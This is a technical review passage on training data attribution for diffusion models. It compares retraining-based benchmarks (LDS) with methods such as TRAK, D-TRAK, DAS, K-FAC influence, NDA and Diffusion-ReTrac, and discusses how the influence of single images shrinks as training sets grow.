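The effect of removing a training example is roughly proportional to its weight in the loss. Epifano and colleagues point out that this weight is about 0.0067 for one of the 150 flowers in Iris, but only about 0.000016 for one MNIST digit. The variation between training seeds does not shrink in the same way as the dataset grows.

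If the measurement has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds, detecting a shift of $\Delta$ at two standard errors takes $R$ models trained with the image and $R$ without it, where

$$R = 8\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2.$$

This gives the 800 models on each side in the earlier example, where the shift was a tenth of $\sigma$. If the training set were ten times larger and the shift ten times smaller, the test would require 80,000 models on each side.

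A rough calculation suggests that the shift could be very small relative to $\sigma$. If the effects of images add up, the standard deviation of a measurement across random half-size subsets is about $\sqrt{N}/2$ times the typical effect of one image, or 112 times for $N = 50{,}000$. At the noise ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues estimated for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, $\sigma$ would be about 207 times the typical effect of one image, and measuring that effect would take about 343,000 models on each side. A diffusion model could have a lower noise ratio, and a very unusual image could have a much larger effect, but testing ordinary images would still take an enormous number of runs.

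Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) report that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of models trained without one example, even when they fail to predict individual training runs. But removing one example from a large dataset barely changes that distribution, so a method that predicted no change could also come close. The paper's clearest results for removing one example come from small networks.

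### Single removals in diffusion models

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) left single images out of a diffusion model's training set, which was small enough to make this practical. They trained one model on 384 small images and 384 more models that each lacked one image. All 385 models had the same starting weights and batch order. To keep the batches aligned, Dai and Gifford replaced each missing image with a black one. Their results therefore measure the effect of replacing an image, and some of the change may come from the black image.

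They then generated 1,024 pictures with the full model, regenerated each one from the same noise with every other model, and ranked the training images by how much their removal changed the picture. For 283 of the pictures, at least one of the eight most influential training images was also among the eight closest to the picture in pixel distance, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Similarity was therefore related to influence, but for nearly three quarters of the pictures the two sets of eight had no image in common.

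Retraining for every image is impractical with larger datasets, so Dai and Gifford also developed an alternative, introduced in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023). They train an ensemble of diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and average their noise predictions. To remove an image, they drop every model trained on it and regenerate the picture with the rest. With four models, for example, each of six images can be used to train a different pair. Dropping models 1 and 2 then removes the influence of the image used to train that pair, but leaves at least one model trained on each of the other five.

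This gives an exact answer about the ensemble without retraining, but it also weakens the influence of other images. In the example, four of the other five images lose one of their two models, so a change in the picture may come partly from those losses. On the 384-image set, the ensemble gave results similar to retraining by one indirect measure. The lists of influential and similar images overlapped for 272 pictures with the ensemble and 283 with retraining.

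Dai and Gifford trained 23 ensembles on datasets of different sizes. With a few hundred training images, the most influential ones looked like the generated picture, but this resemblance faded as the training sets grew. Those comparisons used a linear approximation to dropping models from an ensemble, and the approximation favours similar images. On the 384-image set, it gave overlapping lists for 838 pictures, three times as many as actually dropping the models did.

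They also found that any single source tended to have less influence as the training set grew, and that some pictures were "unattributable", meaning no single source could account for them. But they removed only one source at a time, so such a picture could still depend heavily on a group of similar images.

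## Tests that retrain on random subsets of the training images

Leaving out a random half of the training images changes a diffusion model far more than leaving out one image, so the effects are easier to separate from retraining noise. The main comparisons of attribution methods for diffusion models therefore retrain on random halves. They report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between the outcomes predicted by summing the attribution scores in each subset and the actual outcomes after retraining.

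### The standard benchmark

Zheng and colleagues set up the benchmark that several later studies copied. They drew 64 random subsets, each containing half of a training set, and trained three models with different seeds on each subset, 192 in total. For each test image, they averaged the diffusion loss over the three models, then compared the 64 averages with each subset's summed attribution scores. They did this for 1,000 generated images and 1,000 real images the models had not seen, on five training sets.

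| Training set | Images | Model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 photographs of cars and horses | Diffusion model trained from scratch |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 photographs in ten classes | Diffusion model trained from scratch |
| CelebA | 5,000 celebrity faces | Larger diffusion model trained from scratch |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 artworks in two styles | Stable Diffusion fine-tuned with LoRA |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 artworks in five styles | Stable Diffusion fine-tuned with LoRA |

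Each run trains on half the data, so the 192 runs take about as much computation as 96 full ones. To measure the outcomes, Zheng and colleagues evaluated the loss at all 1,000 timesteps with three noise draws each. For 2,000 pictures and 192 models, that comes to about 1.15 billion passes through the network.

Even then, the result for any one picture is imprecise. With 64 subsets, a rank correlation under about 0.25 could be due to chance, and many of the averages reported below are lower than that. Averaging over 1,000 pictures reduces the uncertainty to about half a percentage point on CIFAR-2, which is enough to compare methods, but an artist can't use that average to judge how reliable the scores are for one particular picture.

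### What random halves can detect

Random halves of the training set differ in many images, spread across the whole set. About half of the CIFAR-2 images are horses, so a random half usually contains between 1,215 and 1,285 of them. If the loss on a generated horse depended mainly on that number, a method that scored every horse photograph 1 and every car photograph 0 would have a high LDS, even though it couldn't tell one horse photograph from another. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that scores reflect moderate shifts in the mix of training images, but weaker evidence that they identify the right individual images.

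The LDS also can't show whether a typical training image helps or harms. All the subsets are the same size, so adding a constant to every score changes every sum equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier example with six images, adding 10 to each score would raise each subset's sum by 30. The LDS would still be 0.8, even though image F's score would now mark it as clearly helpful instead of slightly harmful. The LDS doesn't measure the size of an effect either.

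### Predicting with one retrained model

Mlodozeniec and colleagues added a reference point they call exact retraining in their work on K-FAC influence. They train one more model on each subset and use its measurement as the prediction. This shows how accurate predictions would be if one did the retraining that attribution methods try to avoid.

Exact retraining is a practical ceiling, but a method could in principle exceed it, because the extra model has retraining noise of its own. Let $\lambda$ again be the variance from the training seed divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and let $R$ be the number of seeds behind each measured average. If the noise in different runs is independent, the expected correlation for one retrained model is

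$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/R)}}.$$

Vary and colleagues estimated a ratio of 3.43 for a small classifier. At that ratio, with three seeds per subset, one retrained model would reach a correlation of about 0.32, and scores that predicted the expected outcomes perfectly would reach 0.68. They found a ratio of 0.19 for one of their language models, which would raise the two correlations to 0.89 and 0.97. An LDS of 25% could therefore be respectable or poor, depending on how noisy the diffusion model's training is.

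### TRAK on finished pictures and sampling steps

Georgiev and colleagues' version of TRAK, now known as Journey-TRAK, scores individual steps of the sampling process. Because the benchmark concerns finished pictures, Zheng and colleagues averaged its scores over the 50 steps that produced each picture:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{50} \phi_t(x_t)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi_i.$$

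Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised picture at step $t$, and $\phi_t(x_t)$ is the projected gradient of the loss on it. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier TRAK formula, so $\lambda$ is now the damping constant. Ordinary TRAK uses the gradient for the finished picture instead of the average over steps.

On generated CIFAR-2 pictures, with gradients from 100 timesteps, the averaged Journey-TRAK scores had an LDS of 12.21%, against 15.87% for ordinary TRAK. With 10 timesteps, Journey-TRAK scored higher, at 7.73% against 5.78%. Zheng and colleagues expected Journey-TRAK to score low because it is designed to explain partly denoised pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well it explains a single step.

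Simpler methods did much worse than TRAK on the same pictures. Pixel similarity reached an LDS of at most 5.44%, and CLIP similarity at most 4.01%. On the CelebA faces, pixel similarity scored about −4%. On CIFAR-2, the plain inner product of two gradients reached 4.03% and TracIn 3.70%, so most of TRAK's advantage there came from the inverse matrix. The matrix mattered less for the fine-tuned model on ArtBench-2, where TracIn reached 13.85% and TRAK 20.02%.

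Zheng and colleagues also tested two methods that compute attribution scores by retraining many models. One, called empirical influence, trains models on random halves of the training images. For each image, it subtracts the average loss of the models trained without it from the average loss of those trained with it. This is almost the same calculation as the Banzhaf estimate for contributors, but applied to single images. On generated CIFAR-2 pictures, its LDS was 4.12% with 64 models and 12.97% with 512, still below the 15.87% that TRAK reached with one model. The LDS was probably low because too few models were trained. The 512 noisy losses contain too little information to estimate 5,000 separate effects, and the LDS was still rising steadily at 512 models.

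### D-TRAK and the wrong loss

D-TRAK predicts changes in the diffusion loss using gradients of the squared size of the predicted noise, rather than the more natural choice, gradients of the loss itself. Zheng and colleagues tried this and several other substitutes after finding by accident that other functions could work better. The table shows the LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images, with gradients from 1,000 timesteps projected to 4,096 dimensions. In every row, the outcome to predict is the ordinary diffusion loss.

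| Function whose gradients the method uses | LDS (%) |
|---|---|
| Diffusion loss (TRAK) | 15.46 |
| ELBO | 5.80 |
| Squared size of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 23.94 |
| Average value of the predicted noise | 21.48 |
| Largest value in the predicted noise | 15.94 |

Two other measures of the size of the predicted noise did almost as well as the squared size, at 23.78% and 23.82%.

To look more closely, Zheng and colleagues blended the functions. The gradient of the diffusion loss multiplies the derivatives of the network's output by the error $\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon$, the predicted noise minus the true noise. They replaced the error with

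$$\eta\,\epsilon_\theta - (1-\eta)\,\epsilon$$

and varied $\eta$ from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 gives TRAK, and 1 gives D-TRAK. TRAK had the lowest LDS of all the blends, and the LDS rose as $\eta$ moved away from 0.5 in either direction. Even $\eta = 0$, which leaves out the predicted noise and uses only the random noise added to the image, did better than the theoretically correct choice.

D-TRAK takes its gradients from the squared size of the predicted noise, but it doesn't predict that quantity. With 100 timesteps, its LDS was 0.15% when the outcome was the squared size and 22.62% when the outcome was the diffusion loss. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the squared size may not be close to a sum of effects from individual training images. D-TRAK scores therefore shouldn't be read as estimated changes in anything, though they happen to rank subsets by their loss better than TRAK scores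 do.

D-TRAK also needs less computation than TRAK. With a projection to 32,768 dimensions, D-TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 was 18.82% with 10 timesteps, while TRAK's was 15.87% with 100 timesteps. For a fixed number of gradient evaluations, the choice of timesteps and noise draws affected TRAK more than D-TRAK. With 100 evaluations per image, TRAK scored 16.13% when they were spread over 100 timesteps and 9.13% when they were split into 10 noise draws at each of 10 timesteps. D-TRAK scored 26.02% and 22.07%. Taking all the timesteps from the low-noise end reduced TRAK's LDS to 8.97% but D-TRAK's only to 25.16%.

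Part of D-TRAK's lead over TRAK depends on the settings used. D-TRAK worked best on the fully trained model, while TRAK worked better on versions saved earlier in training. On ArtBench-2, TRAK came close to D-TRAK when it used the best saved version and 1,000 timesteps. It also came close when Zheng and colleagues averaged the scores of eight models trained on random subsets, reaching 26.50% against D-TRAK's 27.20%. On CIFAR-2, the same averaging left a clear gap, with TRAK at 20.67% and D-TRAK at 27.75%. Finding the best saved version requires a set of retrained models, and a user may have only the final version.

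### Comparing predicted noise instead of losses

*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss is the wrong thing to compare, because two models can make different predictions that are equally far from the true noise. In the five-number example, leaving out 10 moves the mean from 4 to 2.5. For a query at 3.25, halfway between the two means, the loss is about 0.28 before and after, although the prediction has moved by 1.5.

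Their method, DAS, instead estimates the squared change in the predicted noise. It treats the network's output as linear in the weights, then takes one step of Newton's method to estimate how the weights would change without image $i$. At one timestep, the score is

$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left\|\frac{g(x)^\top (G^\top G)^{-1} g_i\, r_i}{1 - g_i^\top (G^\top G)^{-1} g_i}\right\|^2.$$

$g(x)$ is the derivative of the predicted noise for the generated picture with respect to the weights, $g_i$ is the same derivative for training image $i$, and $G$ stacks the derivatives for all training images. The residual $r_i$ is the predicted noise minus the true noise for image $i$. The denominator is the regression correction that TRAK omits. To save computation, Lin and colleagues average the derivatives and residuals over timesteps and apply the formula once.

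In the five-number example, the fraction for 10 is the exact shift of −1.5, and the score is its square, 2.25.

Adding squared changes can give the wrong prediction when several images are removed together. Leaving out 1 alone raises the mean by 0.75, so its score is 0.56. Adding the scores of 1 and 10 predicts a squared change of 2.81. But the two shifts have opposite signs, so leaving out both numbers moves the mean only from 4 to 3, a squared change of 1. A DAS score also can't be negative, so the method can't mark an image as harmful. This doesn't lower its LDS, because adding a constant to every score leaves the LDS unchanged.

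DAS still had a higher LDS than the earlier methods. On CIFAR-2 with 1,000 timesteps, it scored 30.58% on generated pictures, compared with 23.94% for D-TRAK and 15.46% for TRAK. The next table compares the methods on generated pictures with 100 timesteps and a projection to 32,768 dimensions. All figures are percentages.

| Training set | Journey-TRAK, averaged | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
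| CIFAR-2 | 12.21 | 15.87 | 25.67 | 30.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.26 | 10.33 | 16.11 | 23.69 |
| CelebA | 10.87 | 14.71 | 21.47 | 30.68 |
| ArtBench-2 | 11.41 | 20.02 | 26.53 | 32.31 |
| ArtBench-5 | 13.31 | 19.54 | 23.85 | 32.77 |

The comparison is less certain for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Lin and colleagues trained one model per subset for those datasets, while Zheng and colleagues describe training three. Yet both studies report the same scores for the older methods, so the DAS scores may come from a noisier benchmark than the older methods' scores do. Extra noise would normally lower an LDS, which suggests that DAS's lead is real.

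Where the studies tested both, every method in the table did better on held-out real images than on generated ones. On CIFAR-2, DAS reached 43.08% on real images and TRAK reached 23.59%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the quality of the generated images may affect attribution, but they did not test this. The lower scores, on generated images, are the relevant ones for explaining a model's output.

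DAS's scores fit the benchmark better than the theory behind them does. The benchmark ranks the retrained models by their loss, which DAS doesn't estimate. Lin and colleagues argue that ranking the models by what DAS does estimate must give the same order if each retrained model predicts the noise as well as any model could. But under that assumption, a model retrained on half the data could never have a higher loss on the picture than the original model, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that leaving out data usually raises the loss.

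Lin and colleagues also tested whether a change in the loss corresponds to a visible change in a picture. They generated 60 pictures with a CIFAR-2 model, retrained it without 1,000 random images, and regenerated the pictures from the same starting noise. The pixel distance between the old and new pictures had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. With only 60 pictures, both correlations are uncertain, and their 95% ranges overlap (roughly 0 to 0.48 and 0.26 to 0.66). Even so, the weak correlation with the loss matters for all the results in the tables, because a method could predict the loss on a picture well and still predict poorly whether the picture itself would look different.

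### K-FAC influence and the choice of damping

The TRAK and D-TRAK figures above also depend on the damping constant, which Zheng and colleagues tuned on the benchmark itself. They tried values from 0.01 to 5 million and reported the highest LDS for each method. This treats the two methods equally but overstates the LDS a user could expect without retrained models to tune on. For that case, they suggest choosing the constant by inspecting the top-ranked images or by building a smaller benchmark.

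Mlodozeniec and colleagues reported results for each method with both the best damping value they found and a default value from earlier work. TRAK and D-TRAK were noticeably less accurate with the default, while K-FAC influence was less sensitive to the damping value.

TRAK often fails when the damping is too small, possibly because the projected gradients have more dimensions than CIFAR-2 has training images. If none of the gradients is a linear combination of the others, then with almost no damping the TRAK formula gives each training image a score of 1 for itself and 0 for every other training image, however similar the two are. With more damping, the scores reflect similarity between images again, so the damping value has a large effect on the ranking.

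K-FAC influence had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, for changes in both the loss and the ELBO. When it used the gradient of the loss, it also had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in all of them, even when D-TRAK's damping was tuned on the benchmark. The correct loss can therefore do better than the wrong one used by D-TRAK if the Hessian is approximated more accurately.

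The advantage seems to come mostly from K-FAC's layer-by-layer structure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used K-FAC to approximate the empirical Fisher, the matrix behind TRAK, and the LDS fell only slightly. The better variant of K-FAC averages gradient products separately for each timestep and noise draw, which already avoids the low rank of TRAK's matrix. They didn't measure how close any of the matrices was to the true Hessian, so the evidence linking a better approximation to better attribution is indirect.

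The gradient of the diffusion loss predicted changes in the ELBO better than the gradient of the ELBO itself, which resembles the puzzle of D-TRAK. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same with TRAK on generated CIFAR-2 images, where the LDS for the ELBO was 11.88% with loss gradients and 8.35% with ELBO gradients.

These results don't settle whether K-FAC influence is better than DAS, because the two studies appeared at about the same time and neither tested the other's method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' scores also aren't comparable with those in the tables above, because they trained their models for longer than Zheng and colleagues did.

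### Scores from image patches alone

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* tests how well attribution works without using the model. Its method, NDA, compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images.

The method starts from the noise prediction that would minimise the loss on a finite training set. This prediction is a weighted average over the training images, with the largest weights on those closest to the noisy picture. A model that made this prediction exactly would only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli showed in 2024 that if a network's prediction at each pixel depends only on a small area around it, and the network treats all positions alike, the best prediction becomes a weighted average over training patches instead. Such a model can combine patches from different images into a new picture.

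NDA uses these weights as scores. For a patch $p_t$ from the generated picture with noise added, the weight of a training patch $u$ is

$$w(u) = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|p_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_v \exp\!\left(-\|p_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\|^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)},$$

where the sum runs over all training patches $v$. Suppose there were only two training patches, at squared distances of 1 and 3, and $\bar\alpha_t$ was 0.5. The closer patch would have a weight of 0.88 and the other 0.12. For each position in the picture, NDA adds up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches in a training image. It then sums over positions and averages over five timesteps, from 100 to 500. It also mixes in weights from half-resolution copies of the patches.

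The best patch size depended on the noise level. At timesteps up to 300, patches 5 to 9 pixels wide worked best on CIFAR-2, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Larger patches worked better at timesteps 400 and 500, and from timestep 600 onward the LDS dropped sharply for every patch size.

The study compares NDA with TRAK and D-TRAK scores that use only 10 timesteps. The table also includes the results that Zheng and colleagues reported for 100 timesteps. All values are the LDS on generated images, in percent.

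| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.01 | 1.69 | 3.03 |
| NDA | 15.91 | 7.41 | 13.92 |
| TRAK, 10 timesteps | 5.78 | 2.20 | 7.02 |
| TRAK, 100 timesteps | 15.87 | 10.33 | 14.71 |
| D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | 18.82 | 11.05 | 16.84 |
| D-TRAK, 100 timesteps | 25.67 | 16.11 | 21.47 |

NDA is far better than CLIP similarity on all three datasets. It also looks clearly better than TRAK with 10 timesteps, but with 100 timesteps TRAK matches it on CIFAR-2, does about as well on CelebA, and does better on CIFAR-10. D-TRAK has a higher LDS than NDA with either number of timesteps.

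NDA still needed retrained models for tuning. Its developers chose the patch sizes, timesteps and other settings by their LDS on real held-out images, then applied them unchanged to the generated images. This is stricter than tuning the damping on the reported benchmark, but anyone without retrained models would have to assume that the same settings suit a new dataset.

NDA reaches an LDS of about 16% on CIFAR-2 without any information about the trained model, so TRAK's similar score doesn't show that its gradients captured anything specific to the model. D-TRAK scores ten points higher, which is better evidence that gradients add information, although the tuned damping may account for part of the gap.

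The benchmark also favours methods like NDA, because averaging over seeds removes much of what is specific to any one training run. NDA gives the same scores for every model trained on the same images, even if one model copied a photograph closely and another barely learned from it.

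## Experiments on why predicted and actual changes differ

A low LDS shows that predicted and actual changes disagree, but not how they disagree. To find out, Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked more closely at the predictions of K-FAC influence.

### Scores from the wrong timestep

Let $\ell_t$ be the diffusion loss on a picture at timestep $t$ alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained models on random halves of CIFAR-2 and measured how $\ell_t$ changed on generated pictures. They tried to predict these changes with influence scores that used the gradient of $\ell_{t'}$, where $t'$ was either $t$ or another timestep. The gradient of $\ell_t$ should work best, because they were predicting changes in $\ell_t$.

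Gradients from noisier timesteps generally predicted changes at less noisy timesteps well, sometimes significantly better than gradients from the less noisy timesteps themselves. Losses at timesteps between 200 and 500 were good proxies for losses at other timesteps.

The ELBO gives more weight to the low-noise timesteps, whose gradients predict poorly. This helps explain why the loss gradient predicted changes in the ELBO better than the ELBO's own gradient did. It remains unclear why the gradients at low-noise timesteps predict poorly.

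Predicted and actual changes may differ because removing half the data is too large a change for a first-order estimate. To test this, Mlodozeniec and colleagues halved the weight of a random subset of the training images instead of removing it, which should have improved the predictions. For timesteps up to 200, however, gradients from the matching timesteps failed completely. Gradients from noisier timesteps gave stronger correlations, but with the wrong sign. Retraining noise could weaken a correlation, but it wouldn't consistently reverse it. The size of the removal therefore can't be the only problem, and the reversal remains unexplained.

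### Removals that nearly always raise the loss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared predicted and actual changes in the loss on 50 generated pictures after removing random halves of CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10. The formula predicted rises and falls about equally often. In the retrained models, the loss rose in the vast majority of cases, and it never fell at timesteps 1, 50 and 100 on CIFAR-2. The pattern seemed to fade by timestep 500.

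The even split follows from the formula. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training images sum to zero, so their influence scores also sum to zero, even with a better approximation of the Hessian. If the formula predicts that removing one half of the images will raise the loss, it must also predict that removing the other half will lower it by the same amount.

The five-number example shows how the actual changes can all be in the same direction. The training set is again 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a mean of 4. The measurement is now the loss on a query at 4.1, which the model already fits well.

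| Number removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.060 | +0.206 |
| 2 | −0.040 | +0.075 |
| 3 | −0.020 | +0.006 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.120 | +1.275 |

The predicted changes in loss sum to zero, but no removal lowers the actual loss. The model already fits the query so closely that any sizeable move in either direction makes the fit worse, which a linear estimate misses. Generated images may behave the same way, since the model that produced them probably fits them well. A model trained on half the data also tends to be worse overall.

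The study also found that the predicted changes were too large, which the example doesn't reproduce. By contrast, Koh and colleagues found in 2019 that influence functions underestimated the effects of removing groups of training examples from supervised models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from their approximation of the Hessian, or from diffusion models learning nearly the same distribution from different subsets of the data.

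Someone who wants to know whether removing certain images would make a picture more or less likely has little reason to trust a prediction that it would become more likely, even though none of this lowers the LDS.

### Why a wrong loss can do better

One explanation for why D-TRAK outperforms TRAK is that replacing the loss changes the empirical Fisher as well as the gradients. This replacement would not change the Gauss–Newton matrix of the network's output.

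Two results suggest that the matrix is at most part of the explanation. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared K-FAC versions of the two matrices, the LDS differed only slightly. They also got better results when they measured the loss in place of the ELBO, even though the loss was the wrong function and the matrix and training gradients stayed the same.

*Concept-TRAK* (2025) gives another explanation. The diffusion loss depends on random noise through both the noisy input and the target, so its gradient is unreliable unless averaged over many draws. D-TRAK instead uses the squared size of the predicted noise, which depends on the random draw only through the input. This fits the finding that D-TRAK needs fewer timesteps than TRAK, but D-TRAK kept its lead on CIFAR-2 even with all 1,000 timesteps. If noisy targets were the main problem, Zheng and colleagues' blend that kept only the random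 noise should also have done worst, but it did better than the correct loss.

In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices separately. Their method, TID, estimates how much the network's output would change around a generated picture, much as DAS does. It takes the gradient of the sum of all output values, rescales it with a K-FAC version of the empirical Fisher, and divides each layer's gradient by its length. It also adds the same noise to the generated picture and every training image before comparing them.

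Each variant was tested by removing its top-ranked images from CIFAR-10, retraining the model and regenerating the pictures. The score in the table is roughly the probability that a picture changed more after this removal than after removing the same number of random images, averaged over four measures of similarity. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Version of the method | Score |
|---|---|
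| Full method | 0.835 |
| Gradient of the squared size of the output | 0.814 |
| Gradient of the diffusion loss | 0.757 |
| Separate noise for each image | 0.758 |
| Gradient lengths kept | 0.783 |
| Residual included | 0.832 |
| Residual and regression correction included | 0.838 |
| Gauss–Newton matrix of the output | 0.792 |

The squared size did better than the correct loss here too, although this model was trained to predict the clean image instead of the noise. The wrong loss can therefore do better even when the target isn't random. The standard error of the full method's score was 0.027, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

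Using separate noise for each image lowered the score as much as switching to the diffusion loss did. Liu and colleagues argue that gradients computed with different noise differ partly because of the noise, which hides the relationship between the images. The result supports the idea that noisy gradients harm attribution, but not the specific claim about D-TRAK.

The better-justified matrix did worse in this test, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues had found it slightly better. The two studies used different networks and tests, and only Liu and colleagues normalised the gradients. The terms that the exact regression formula requires made almost no difference. So far, the choice of function and the handling of noise seem to matter more than the matrix, but no experiment has fully explained why D-TRAK works.

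### Images that look influential because of their timestep

*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the length of the gradients is another source of error. The paper adapted TracIn, which compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training. The adapted method, Diffusion-TracIn, uses the timestep and noise drawn for each training image during training, but averages over many timesteps for the generated image.

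In a diffusion model trained on 10,000 artworks, gradients tended to be longer at noisier timesteps, regardless of the image. At one checkpoint, an image's rank by gradient length had a correlation of 0.7 with how close its timestep was to the one that would give it the longest gradient. An image could therefore look influential only because a noisy timestep was sampled for it during training.

To measure the effect on the rankings, Xie and colleagues took 500 images with scores near zero for one picture. They then used the same model to recalculate each image's score at the timestep where that image's gradient had the largest norm. The images rose an average of 4,287 places in the ranking by size of influence.

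Their correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides every gradient by its length. With $\hat g = g/\|g\|$, the score of training image $x$ for picture $z$ is

$$\text{score}(x,z) = \sum_{k} \eta_k \left(\frac{1}{|S|\,m}\sum_{t \in S}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat g_{k,t,i}(z)\right)^{\!\top} \hat g_k(x),$$

where $k$ runs over the saved points, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, $S$ is a set of evenly spaced timesteps, and $i$ runs over $m$ noise draws.

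Suppose the picture's gradient has length 1. Image A's gradient also has length 1, and its cosine with the picture's gradient is 0.8. Image B's gradient has a cosine of only 0.2, but its length is 5 because training drew B at a noisy timestep. TracIn gives B the higher score, 1.0 against 0.8. After normalisation, A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2.

Xie and colleagues first tested the correction on a model trained on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. Given a picture of a zero, Diffusion-TracIn and Diffusion-ReTrac both ranked the zeros highest. Given an aeroplane, Diffusion-ReTrac correctly identified the aeroplanes, but Diffusion-TracIn often ranked zeros among the top influences and did worse than choosing images at random, which would pick an aeroplane 96% of the time. The zeros that Diffusion-TracIn chose had timesteps at or near those that gave the largest gradients.

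The next experiment measured how often different pictures had the same top influences. The table shows the share of distinct images among the top-ten lists for 16 test pictures.

| Training set | Diffusion-TracIn | Diffusion-ReTrac |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 31.3% | 95.6% |
| ArtBench-2 | 29.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 85.6% |

Random lists drawn from 100,000 images would have almost no images in common, so more variety doesn't mean more accuracy. Xie and colleagues didn't retrain any models without the top-ranked images. The best retraining evidence for normalisation comes from Liu and colleagues, whose score fell from 0.835 to 0.783 when they kept the gradient lengths.

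Normalisation also discards information about how much each example matters. In the five-number example, the gradient for 10 is six times as long as the gradient for 3, and removing 10 moves the mean six times as far. Dividing by length would make the two numbers look equally important. Averaging each training gradient over many timesteps, as K-FAC influence does, evens out the effect of which timesteps are sampled without discarding the length, although the noisier timesteps may still dominate the average.

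The bias has less effect on finding outliers. When Xie and colleagues ranked the mixed dataset by self-influence, images of zeros made up 88% of the top 200 with Diffusion-TracIn and 84.5% with Diffusion-ReTrac. Outliers tend to have large gradients at any timestep, so this test can hide the bias.

### What happens as the training set grows

If leaving out data hardly changed the model, even perfect scores would have little to predict. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this with face photographs in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They filtered out duplicates, then trained pairs of networks on two sets of the same size with no photographs in common. They then generated a face from each network, starting from the same noise.

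With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced photographs from its own set, so the two faces were different. With 1,000, the faces resembled training photographs but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled any photograph in either set. These networks also removed noise equally well from training photographs and new ones. Kadkhodaie and colleagues concluded that the learned model had become essentially independent of the particular training set.

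Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the same thing with CIFAR-10, for measurements as well as pictures. Above a certain training set size, models trained on separate sets gave nearly the same log-probability, ELBO and diffusion loss for any generated picture. The ELBO seemed to stop changing much at a smaller size than the loss did. When two models trained on different random halves of the data were compared on a pair of pictures, it was extremely rare for them to give the higher probability to different pictures.

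This doesn't contradict the positive LDS results on CIFAR-10. The measurements are nearly constant compared with the differences between pictures, but the LDS ranks retrained models on one picture at a time, so it can detect a consistent order among very small differences. A method could therefore have a respectable LDS for changes too small to matter.

Dai and Gifford used their ensembles to measure how the effect of a single source varies with the size of the training set. They define a picture's counterfactual radius as the largest change that removing any one source can make to it. A source was a single image in some datasets and all the images of one artist or celebrity in others. Across 23 ensembles, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius fell steadily as the sets grew. Extending the trend to 100 million images gives changes too small to see, but that is about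 600 times the size of their largest training set.

A radius of zero means no single source was necessary for the picture. Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on about 60,000 handwritten digits in pure black and white, divided at random into 190 sources, to look for such cases. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, removing any one source (roughly 316 training images) left every pixel unchanged. They suggest that such pictures might fall outside existing copyright standards, because the model could have produced them without access to any particular source.

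Training length matters as well as dataset size. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2025) cites work by Favero and colleagues in which diffusion models became more sensitive to changes in their training data the longer they trained. A dataset large enough to make one model insensitive to such changes might therefore not be large enough for a model trained for longer.

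### One image or a large group

The effect of removing one image can shrink almost to zero while the effect of removing a group stays the same. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 copies of each of the five numbers, so the mean is still 4. Removing a single 10 lowers the mean by 0.0012, and removing a random half of the 5,000 numbers typically moves it by about 0.045. Removing all the 10s still lowers it by 1.5.

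The experiments with separate or random sets leave the mix of images almost unchanged. Two random sets of 100,000 faces contain nearly the same proportions of old and young people, so it is less surprising that training on them produces the same model. These experiments can't show what would happen if someone removed every image of an old man.

Removing a coherent group of training images does change the model. Dai and Gifford also retrained models with one class of handwritten digits or clothing left out each time, and the models generally produced the missing class much less often. The exception was pullovers, which appeared to become more common, probably because the classifier confused them with dresses and shirts.

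Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, made a similar comparison with the two styles in ArtBench-2. They retrained one model without a whole style and another without the same number of images, chosen at random and evenly from both styles. They then measured how much higher the first model's error was than the second's on the removed style, and subtracted the same difference on the other style. The result was positive for both styles, at 0.0013 for ukiyo-e prints and 0.0015 for post-impressionist paintings. The change in error therefore depended on the style of the removed images as well as their number.

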